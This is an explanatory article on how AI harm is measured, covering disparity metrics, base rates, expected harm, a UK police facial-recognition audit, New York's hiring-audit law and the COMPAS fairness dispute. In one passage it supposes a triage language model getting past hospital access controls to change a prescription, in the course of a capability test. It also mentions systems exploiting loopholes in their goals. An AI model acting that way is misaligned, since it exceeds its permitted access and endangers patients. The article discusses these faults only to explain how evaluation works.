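# Disparity metrics and probability estimates as measures of AI harm

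## What does it mean to measure harm from AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems rank job applicants, score defendants for judges, sort hospital patients and write software, and some of what they do hurts people. Researchers measure harm from AI in two main ways. Those who work on AI fairness, a field that overlaps with AI ethics, use disparity metrics, which compare how a system treats different groups. One such metric compares how often a risk score wrongly flags Black and white defendants. Those who work on AI safety worry mostly about harms larger than any that AI has yet caused, so they ask people to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, set the number of deaths or the amount of damage that would count as one, and test whether AI systems have abilities that could cause one. The two groups do not always mean the same things by "harm" and "risk".

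### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm leaves somebody worse off. A hazard is something that could cause harm, and a risk is a harm weighted by its probability. For example, a hospital emergency department might use an AI system to predict from patients' records which new arrivals will deteriorate within a day, so that staff can see them first. If the system fails to flag a patient with a burst appendix, who then develops sepsis in the waiting room, that patient has suffered a harm. The system's tendency to miss people with sparse medical records is a hazard, even on a night when no such patient comes in. The size of the risk depends on how many of these patients come in, how often the system misses them, and how badly the wait harms them.

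Measuring harm also requires a baseline of what would have happened without the AI system. If an AI system sends a patient to the waiting room, and the nurse who used to do the triage would have done the same, it is far from obvious that the system made the patient worse off. A measure that counts every bad outcome after an AI decision includes injuries that would have happened anyway and does not account for those the system prevented.

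*Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states), gives regulators separate terms for actual harms ("AI incidents") and potential dangers ("AI hazards"). Its definition of an incident, reproduced on the blog beSpacific, covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A discriminatory job rejection and an explosion at a power station could both qualify. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of computing research, classifies harms differently, using five categories: representational harms (such as demeaning a group), allocative harms (such as withholding a loan), quality-of-service harms (working worse for some users), interpersonal harms, and harms to social systems. The OECD's post *Name it to tame it* points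 out that someone has to decide which types and severities to include before incidents can be counted.

"Risk" causes more confusion than either of the other words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses, including an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American study of nuclear accidents, introduced this last sense into risk analysis, and some analysts now accept no other. Several philosophers object that the technical definitions leave out things a risk assessment should include. In discussions of AI, someone who calls a biased lending model "a risk" probably means a cause, while someone who puts "the risk" of an AI disaster at 5% is giving a probability without saying how bad the disaster would be.

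### Choosing a quantity to stand for harm

A broken leg is plain to see, but how much worse off it leaves its owner is not. Social scientists call a quantity that nobody can observe directly a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought their methods to computing. The researcher says what the construct means, picks observable properties thought to be related to it, and states the assumptions that link the two. Every link can fail, and even a simple measurement needs assumptions. Write each measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error:

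measured height = true height + error

The average of many height measurements approaches the true value if the errors scatter evenly around zero. But on dating websites, men overstate their height more often than women and by more, and collecting more data does not remove this gender-related error.

Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree and break it into several questions, including whether the measure covers the whole construct, whether it agrees with other sound measures of the same thing, and whether it accidentally picks up something else. Their most telling example comes from American healthcare, where hospitals used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illness. Many of these systems used a patient's predicted future cost of care as a proxy for need.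 But cost also reflects access to care, and Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such system and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Testing how accurately the system predicted cost would not have revealed the problem, which was the use of cost to measure need.

Agreement between two measures can also mislead. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. It would probably correlate well with other tools that use arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) traces fairness-related harms in general to such mismatches between a concept and how it is measured, and gives the example of an employer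 who uses past salary to measure an employee's quality.

Safety research has the same difficulty with abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that an ability of a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, is a construct, so several tests of mathematical reasoning should agree if they measure the same thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting these benchmarks offered evidence that the test measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly half of the articles that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition, and "harmlessness" is one of the contested terms. The percentages are approximate because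 reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately, and the sample covers conference papers up to 2024, not the tests that AI companies run in-house. Still, safety research cannot claim more reliable measurements than fairness research just because it tests machines.

### The prediction table and base rates

Many disparity metrics start from a table that compares a system's predictions with what happened. Each patient in the invented hospital falls into one of four cells. A true positive is a patient the system flagged who then deteriorated, and a false positive is a flagged patient who stayed stable. A false negative is a patient who deteriorated without being flagged, and a true negative is an unflagged patient who stayed stable. Suppose 1,000 patients from each of two groups arrive in a month.

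| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorated (base rate) | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) |
| True positives | 160 | 40 |
| False negatives | 40 | 10 |
| False positives | 80 | 95 |
| True negatives | 720 | 855 |
| False negative rate | 40 of 200 = 20% | 10 of 50 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 = 10% | 95 of 950 = 10% |
| Share of flags that were right | 160 of 240 = 67% | 40 of 135 = 30% |

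The base rate is how common the outcome is in a group. The false negative rate is the share of deteriorating patients whom the system missed, and the false positive rate is the share of stable patients whom it flagged. Both are the same for A and B. Yet a flag on a patient from group A is right two times in three and a flag on a patient from group B less than one time in three. Nothing in the system's error rates differs between the groups; the base rate does all the work:

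share of flags that are right = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, t is the share of deteriorating patients whom the system catches (80%), and f is the false positive rate. An analyst who compares false positive rates will find no gap, while one who checks predictive parity, which requires flags to be right equally often in every group, will find a gap of 37 percentage points. Both calculations are correct, and researchers have based rival formal definitions of fairness on these different rates.

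The effect is extreme when events are rare. If only one patient in 10,000 deteriorated and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 1,250 would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to warning systems for very rare disasters.

The table does not show which error is worse. Scientists usually guard harder against false positives, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aeroplane engine that may have a serious defect, where it is better to delay a sound aircraft than to fly a faulty one. Triage seems closer to the engine case. Patients can also be counted in the wrong cell. If the system passed over a patient who went home and died there, the hospital's records may count that patient as a true negative, while a flagged patient whom prompt treatment kept stable will look like a false positive.

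### Frequencies, credences and expected harm

The 10% in the table is an observed frequency, because 80 of the 800 stable patients were flagged. When someone gives a 10% probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe this century, that number is a credence, a measure of how strongly they believe it, since there is no list of centuries to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes degrees of confidence from physical probabilities, such as the chance that an atom decays, and from the support that evidence gives a claim.

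Defining probability as the observed proportion also causes problems. A coin tossed only once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however it was weighted, as would any other one-off event. The proportion also depends on which group is counted. A man's chance of reaching 80 differs according to whether an actuary classes him with men, non-smokers or professors, and the triage patient's chance of deteriorating likewise depends on the group in which the hospital places her.

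Credences, or degrees of belief, can be assigned to one-off events, but people can reasonably disagree about them. On the most permissive view, a person's credences need only obey the laws of probability and change properly with new evidence. Two people can meet both requirements and still put the probability of the same catastrophe at 1% and 50%. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a stricter standard, that credences should match actual frequencies. For example, someone's confidence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome should match the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Applying this standard requires many similar cases. In engineering, the failure rate of a part with a long service record is close to a known frequency, but experts' estimates for a new type of part are not. Forecasts about future AI are much more like the estimates for a new part.

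Expected harm puts both kinds of probability into one sum. Multiply each possible harm by its probability, then add:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

The hypothetical system misses 50 patients a month. If past records show that one missed patient in ten dies, the first term is 5 deaths. Suppose an engineer estimates that a faulty update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling triage next month in every hospital that uses the software, and that 2,000 people would die if it did. That adds 2 deaths, for a total of 7. If a colleague puts the chance at 1 in 100 instead, the total is 25. The formula gives both terms equal weight, although the first is based on patient records and the second on someone's judgement.

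Estimating the probability of joint failures takes particular care because failures can share a cause. Three safety valves that each fail once in 1,000 times would all fail together once in a billion times if their failures were independent, but more often if one fire can destroy all three. Similarly, hospitals that run the same model share its faults, so they can fail at the same time.

### Where the two practices come from

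Fairness research took part of its agenda from discrimination law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a hiring requirement that disproportionately excluded Black applicants could be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless the employer showed that the requirement was related to the job. A difference in rates between groups became evidence of a wrong. Statisticians who worked on educational and employment tests supplied ways to compare how well a test predicts outcomes for different groups. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* also names critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology as sources. From these, the field took the idea that a system can reproduce old inequalities while working exactly as its designers intended.

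Safety research grew out of decision theory, which studies rational choice when outcomes are uncertain, and the risk analysis of reactors and other engineered systems. Roytburg and Miller trace its concern with human extinction to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. They trace its technical programme to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on faults such as exploiting loopholes in the goal a system's designers set. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and then look for ways to reduce the total risk.

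Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the boundary between the fields is a mistake and that AI safety should include all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias. They grant that some work falls outside even this broad definition. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over others are not naturally about harm, and proposals for accountability aim first at justice for people whom a system has already harmed. A measure of harm therefore cannot cover everything that fairness research addresses. For example, a court that uses a secret score may wrong a defendant even if the score is accurate and the sentence is no harsher than it would have been without the score.

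Many researchers work on both AI ethics and AI safety. Häggström, a mathematician, has aimed to do so, though he places his own contributions mostly in safety. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he describes the difference between the fields as mainly one of emphasis. He would drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term", since many experts now expect the decisive advances within years. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 51.0% had published on both safety and ethics, yet 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. The 51.0% probably overstates the overlap, because the sorting relied on keywords, and one paper with a term from each list was enough to classify its author as "mixed".

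### One hospital, four measures

Disparity metrics calculated from the table show no gap between the two groups in the triage system's false positive rates, but a gap of 37 percentage points in how often a flag is correct. A disparity metric would also show no gap in missed patients if the system missed every patient it should have flagged in both groups.

An incident count includes only reported cases. When a nurse reports the appendix case, the count goes up by one. Most of the other 49 patients whom the system missed that month may never be counted, because nobody connected their decline with the software. The count also leaves out how many patients went through triage, so it can't give a rate. Such gaps are common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries and quoted in Computer Weekly, data on how common and how severe AI harms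 are remain limited for most risks.

As an example of a capability measure, suppose the triage software runs on a general-purpose language model that can write to patients' records. Testers build a copy of the hospital's network and check whether the model can get past the access controls and change a prescription. If it succeeds, they know that it can do this, but not how often it would in a working hospital. The same international report calls the difference between test results and real-world risk the "evaluation gap".

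The engineer's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is the catastrophe forecast. It covers every hospital that uses the software and does not distinguish between group A and group B. It concerns a kind of risk that the international report, as quoted by ASIS International, describes as having "not yet materialized". A month without a failure would be very weak evidence against this estimate, and only slightly stronger evidence against the colleague's estimate of 1 in 100.

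If the hospital then buys a better model that misses 20 patients in group A instead of 40, and still misses 10 in group B, fewer people die. But the gap in false negative rates rises from zero to 10 percentage points. The incident log may not change at all, and if the new model is more capable in general, it may well be better at breaking into the records.

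## What does a disparity metric show, and what can an audit establish?

To identify someone from a photograph, British police can search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million pictures of people in custody. Face-matching software compares the new picture with the stored ones and returns those that look most alike. In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published an independent test of this software by the National Physical Laboratory. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the error rates by group, along with sample sizes and standard errors, so readers can trace a single disparity metric from the photographs behind it to the claims people have made with it.

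### How the laboratory tested the software

The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. Police can set a match threshold, so that the software returns only stored pictures that score above it. If the person in the new picture has no picture in the database, the correct result is an empty list, and anything the software returns is a false match. The false positive identification rate is the share of such searches that go wrong:

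false positive identification rate = searches for people not in the database that return any picture above the threshold ÷ all searches for people not in the database

It works like the false positive rate in the hospital table, except that it counts searches, so a search that returns one wrong face adds as much to the rate as a search that returns fifty.

To know which matches are false, the testers must know who is in every picture. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76. London's Metropolitan Police had recruited them in 2022 from the police cadets and through agencies for actors and extras. Of these volunteers, 168 described themselves as white, 111 as Black and 98 as Asian. Each had about ten pictures taken, some posed like custody photographs and others closer to snapshots or selfies. The laboratory searched for these faces among roughly 180,000 real custody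 photographs, with about 30,000 for each combination of sex and the three ethnic groups. In 3,914 searches, the database did not include the volunteer's own picture. In another 3,513 it did, which let the laboratory measure how often the software found the right person.

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The gaps between white subjects and the other two groups were much too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Asian and Black subjects could be. The figure for Black subjects is an average of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. An analyst who compared only ethnic groups would greatly overestimate the measured rate for Black men and underestimate the rate for Black women by nearly half.

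### The same gap as a difference and as a ratio

There are two common ways to compare the rates for Black and white subjects:

difference: 5.5% − 0.04% = 5.46 percentage points

ratio: 5.5% ÷ 0.04% = 137.5, or about 138 to 1

The difference between the rates translates directly into numbers of errors. In 10,000 searches for Black people who are not in the database and 10,000 for white people who are not, these rates would produce 550 and 4 false positives, a difference of 546. But the difference alone doesn't show that white subjects hardly experienced the problem. A difference of 5.46 points could also separate rates of 45% and 50.46%, where the software would fail both groups about equally often.

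A ratio makes that contrast obvious but doesn't show how common the error is. The ratio would still be 138 to 1 if the software made 138 errors per billion searches for one group and one per billion for the other, though hardly anyone would then be affected. It is also unstable when the smaller rate is close to zero. The laboratory gives the white rate as 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04%. The standard error equals the average when one volunteer accounts for all the errors in a group, and with about ten pictures per volunteer, a rate this low probably means a single false match. If a second white volunteer had also produced one, the ratio would have fallen to about 69 to 1, and with no false matches it would have been undefined. The difference between the two rates would barely have changed in either case.

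The difference is also uncertain, mostly because only 111 Black volunteers took part. Their rate has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a rough 95% interval for the difference is 2.5 to 8.4 points. There is strong evidence of a large gap but only weak evidence that the ratio is 138. Anyone who quotes the ratio should also give the two rates.

### What the match threshold does to the gap

The laboratory repeated the comparison at five thresholds. The differences and ratios below follow from its published rates.

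| Threshold | False positives, Black subjects | False positives, white subjects | Difference | Ratio | Right person found, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 39.4 points | 4.4 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 21.3 points | 9.9 to 1 | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.46 points | 138 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6 points | undefined | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 points | undefined | 91.9% |

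As the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.80, the difference shrank to about a seventh of its size while the ratio grew thirtyfold. The stricter threshold reduced false matches in both groups, but judged by the ratio alone, the software would seem less fair. At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it found fewer of the people it should have found, and a new gap appeared between groups. It found 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. Whether a missed match harms the person in the picture depends on the case, since it hurts a missing person who goes unidentified but helps a burglar who escapes.

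Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test. According to internal documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold at which the bias was much smaller. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the council announced the higher threshold to chief constables in November 2024 and lowered it later that month.

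The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. We can't tell from this how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match may be the wrong person. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only 8 percentage points. The much steeper fall in practice could mean that blurry security footage scores lower than the volunteers' clear photographs, or that many of the earlier matches were false. Probably both are true, but we can't tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

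The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the system correctly finds over 99% of people at the police's own setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate fits a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm that, it says, "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a parliamentary letter to the home secretary, asks whether the police must use those settings or may choose others.

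### From a false match to an arrest

A false match puts a stranger's photograph in front of a police officer. Whether anyone is harmed depends on what officers do next. The expected number of wrongful arrests in a group is a product of several quantities:

wrongful arrests = searches for people not in the database × false positive rate × share of false matches that reviewers accept × share of accepted matches that lead to arrest

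Police run about 25,000 searches a month. Suppose 2,000 of them are for Black people who are not in the database and 2,000 are for white people who are not in it. At the laboratory's rates for a threshold of 0.8, about 110 of the searches for Black people and fewer than one of the searches for white people would return a false match. If reviewers wrongly accepted one in twenty of these matches, and one in five of the accepted matches led to an arrest, police would wrongly arrest about one person a month from the searches for Black people and about one every ten years from the searches for white people. The monthly total of searches and the false positive rates are real, but the other numbers are assumptions for which no published figures exist.

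Even the false positive rates might not carry over. The national database is about a hundred times the size of the test database, so each search has many more chances to hit a lookalike. It also has a different mix of people, and the pictures police submit are often worse.

The people at risk also differ somewhat from the people the percentages describe. The laboratory sorted false matches by the ethnicity of the person in the submitted picture. The person who could be arrested is the stranger in the database, who usually belongs to the same group, but not always. To see who those strangers would be, the laboratory adjusted its results at a threshold of 0.70 to reflect a mix of searches based on arrest figures. Black women were 1% of arrests in the six groups it considered but 9% of the closest false matches, while white men were 69% of arrests and 29% of the closest false matches. The laboratory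 also noted that the choice of whom to search for can affect these shares more than the software's bias does.

Human review is the main safeguard. A trained operator checks the results, an investigating officer checks them again, and police are supposed to find other evidence before acting. The laboratory did not test any of this. Review could shrink the gap if officers reject most false matches, but it could also widen it, since people tend to be worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects the police, reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. Biometric Update describes a Home Office survey of 779 database users in which about a third wrongly thought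 a match counts as legal evidence of identity or were unsure.

*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, in January 2026. Facial recognition software matched him with footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited, and an officer compared the two faces and agreed with the match. Police then arrested him at home in Southampton, 100 miles away, and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology, though the force denies that the arrest was unlawful.

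His case shows that a false match can survive human review, but it cannot show that ethnicity caused this particular match, because the software sometimes makes errors for white people too. Establishing a disparity in arrests would require counting wrongful arrests by group and comparing them with the number of searches. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. The inspectorate later could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI harms, includes a press report about the error rate in the laboratory's test, but that report does not document an arrest.

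### What it takes to audit a system

The laboratory's test is an audit, a structured test of a particular system against a stated standard. Under this standard, a system counts as equitable if the groups' results do not differ, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if the difference is of no consequence for the people affected. The second condition is easier to meet with a small sample, because a gap then has to be larger to be distinguished from chance. The laboratory chose a cohort of 401 partly to avoid this problem.

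A dispute over an earlier test shows why sample size matters. The Metropolitan Police had said that another system, which scans crowds with live cameras, showed no significant bias at the settings it used. According to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, the sociologist Pete Fussey objected that this claim rested on only seven false matches. With so few errors, a test could miss even a substantial gap, so failing to find significant bias does not rule it out.

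Test conditions also affect measured accuracy. Essex Police commissioned two evaluations of one live facial recognition system, and Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports both results. The National Physical Laboratory found that the system recognised 89% of the people it should have recognised. University of Cambridge researchers, who sent paid actors past the cameras, found that it recognised 50.7% at the same threshold. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) reports that environmental conditions affected recognition in both studies. An accuracy figure for the system would therefore mean little without a description of where and how it was measured.

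An audit's results also apply only to the software version it tests. The software on the police database was already out of date when the laboratory's results appeared. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* compares versions that the manufacturer, Cognitec, submitted to a separate testing programme. For the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, the false match rate fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in a 2024 one. These rates are not comparable with the laboratory's, which measure something different, but they suggest that the police could have reduced the problem by updating their software.

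### The four-fifths rule and the impact ratio

Audits of hiring tools usually compare selection rates across groups. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough screen for discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Suppose a tool that sorts job applications passes 100 of 200 men and 35 of 100 women. The men's selection rate is 50% and the women's is 35%:

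impact ratio = 35% ÷ 50% = 0.70

The tool fails the rule, though it would barely pass if it let through five more women. Failing does not establish that the employer broke the law, because under the principle from *Griggs v. Duke Power* the employer can still argue that its requirement is job-related.

The impact ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, well above the usual 0.8 threshold. But the same tool rejects 2% of men and 10% of women, so women are five times as likely to be rejected. The ratio is also unstable in small samples. If 10 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women pass, it is 0.6, and two more successful women would bring it to 1.

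Although a few people can change the result substantially, researchers mostly don't report how uncertain their figures are. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 metrics used to evaluate hiring tools, and the 22 studies that used them. Of 28 sets of results, 21 gave a single figure with no estimate of how much it might vary, and only four gave such an estimate for every result. The review covers academic studies from one earlier survey, so it doesn't show what commercial auditors do, but there is little reason to expect them to be more careful.

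The review also found that 20 of the 21 metrics measure the size of a disparity, not the probability that one will occur. Wilson and colleagues treat that size as the severity of the harm, which seems to overstate what the metrics measure. An impact ratio of 0.5 means that one group passes half as often as another, whether the rejected applicants lost a career or one of twenty similar jobs they had applied for that week.

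Their reanalysis of an earlier experiment is more persuasive. In that experiment, a language model ranked CVs that differed only in their names, which suggested Black or white men and women. For white men against Black men, the average impact ratio was 0.763. The 95% interval was narrow, from 0.759 to 0.768, because there were thousands of job adverts. Yet the ratio in individual job searches ranged from 0.042 to 1. With a threshold of 0.8, 55% of the searches counted as discriminatory. When Wilson and colleagues moved the threshold to 0.67, roughly the smallest gap that a standard significance test would detect in a shortlist of 50, only 21% did. The choice of threshold changed the answer far more than sampling error could, and more data would not settle which threshold to use.

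### A law that required audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers who use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and must tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply.

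Few employers seem to have published anything. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover only tools that carry decisive weight in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer who ignored the law from one who had no duty to publish. An employer whose tool scored badly also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, so the published ratios are probably not typical.

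Enforcement relied heavily on complaints, and applicants rarely know enough to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had received two complaints in two years. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The record of Local Law 144 is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to get audits done than of how fair hiring tools are.

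### When the system predicts the wrong thing

An auditor also cannot determine from an impact ratio whether a system selects people for the right reason. The best-known example is the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, which used cost as a proxy for need. An auditor with only the selection rates would have seen that few of the selected patients were Black, and the hospital could have replied that fewer Black patients needed the programme.

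Obermeyer and colleagues could test that reply because they had the patients' medical records as well as the scores. They compared Black and white patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were sicker. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the software had selected equally sick patients at equal rates, the Black share of those selected would have risen from about 18% to 47%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost. With that version, the gap in chronic illnesses between Black and white patients with the same score was 84% smaller.

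This audit did about as well as an audit can. It found a disparity, traced it to one design decision, and showed that a different decision would reduce it. But it needed records of illness that were independent of the software's target. The same approach is harder with tools like COMPAS, which predicts new arrests, because no one has a complete record of who committed crimes. The audit also did not have to settle which error rates should be equal, a question on which researchers still disagree.

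### What US law now does with a disparity

US lawyers call the kind of unintended discrimination at issue in *Griggs* disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies, in the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, moved in September 2025 to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintentional discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

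Job applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and the president cannot repeal a statute. The order also does not change Local Law 144. Applicants' main loss is the commission as an investigator. It could demand an employer's records and calculate selection rates for everyone, while a rejected applicant knows only their own result. The impact ratio means the same as it did before April 2025, but fewer people who can obtain the data now have a reason to calculate it.

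British public bodies have a different obligation under the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires them to consider how their work affects different groups. The Home Office cites that duty in its response to the laboratory's findings. The duty did not lead to prompt disclosure. Police chiefs had known of the bias for over a year, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of it only about a week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

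### What audits miss

Auditors can compare only the groups they have recorded. The laboratory's volunteers included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, but its tables give no separate rate for them, and it did not examine disability. Under Local Law 144, an auditor may leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the required ratios do not cover age or disability. These omissions are often statistically justified, since a rate based on a handful of people is close to meaningless. But they mean the method protects the smallest groups least.

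Unlogged decisions are a bigger gap. Police rules require each force to check a sample of its face searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two forces in England and Wales had audited the correct number, seven had not appointed an auditor, and 22 had sent in incomplete figures or none. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the ICO audited five forces and recommended that all of them keep full logs of their use of facial recognition. After Choudhury's arrest, an officer told him there was no need to raise the case for wider learning because a review of the technology was already under way. If other forces treat complaints the same way, an auditor who later looks for wrongful arrests will find fewer than there were.

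Some objections would remain even if the software's error rates were equal across groups. A force could make the false positive rates equal by raising the white rate to 5.5%, which would harm more people and help no one. Even if the software never made a false match, people could still question whether police should search millions of photographs of people they have arrested, some of whom they never charged. Choudhury's picture was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Inspectors have also found pictures there that forces should have deleted. The laboratory measured accuracy across groups, which could not show whether his picture belonged in the database.

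## Why are there so many definitions of fairness, and what do critics object to?

The best-known argument over disparity metrics concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 journalists concluded that it was biased against Black people, but the company that made it studied the same data and disagreed. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, and within a year researchers proved that a score like this one could not satisfy both.

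### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses the scores of everyone the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, which the journalists obtained through a public records request. They then searched court records to see whom police had arrested for a new offence within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated 5 or above as a flag because the guide from COMPAS's developer says that agencies supervising defendants take more interest in medium and high scores. The percentages below follow from ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants.

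| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated white defendants as low risk far more often than Black defendants. Its errors tended to overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by white defendants.

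Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, later renamed itself equivant. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company's defence was predictive parity, meaning that a flag was right about equally often in both groups. The gap of 4 percentage points in the table is just small enough to be due to chance. In reply, ProPublica agreed that about 60% of flagged people in each group reoffended, but said that the disparity was in the other 40%.

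A flaw in the data affects one side's figures more than the other's. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had built their two-year samples wrongly, keeping people with less than two years of records if they had been rearrested but dropping them if they had not. This made reoffending look more common than it was and inflated the share of flags that were correct. It should hardly change the error rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

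### Five definitions of fairness

Demographic parity requires a system to flag the same share of every group. COMPAS fails this test because it flags 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. The definition doesn't depend on what people go on to do, so a score could satisfy it by flagging the wrong people in equal proportions. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) finds demographic parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending. It suits hiring better, and the impact ratio tests a version of it by comparing the rates at which groups are selected.

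Equalized odds requires both false positive rates and false negative rates to be equal across groups, and COMPAS meets neither requirement. Predictive parity compares how often people who received the same flag went on to reoffend, while equalized odds compares how often people who behaved the same way were flagged. A defendant who will not reoffend therefore has good reason to care about equalized odds, but a judge who wants to know how far to trust a flag needs predictive parity.

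A system can meet any of these group standards and still treat particular people arbitrarily. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar results. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, give the example of Apple's credit card. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak reported that his credit limit was ten times his wife's although their finances were similar. Deciding who counts as similar is difficult. In their experiments, Rahman and colleagues match people on a single characteristic in each dataset, and matching on something else would produce different pairs.

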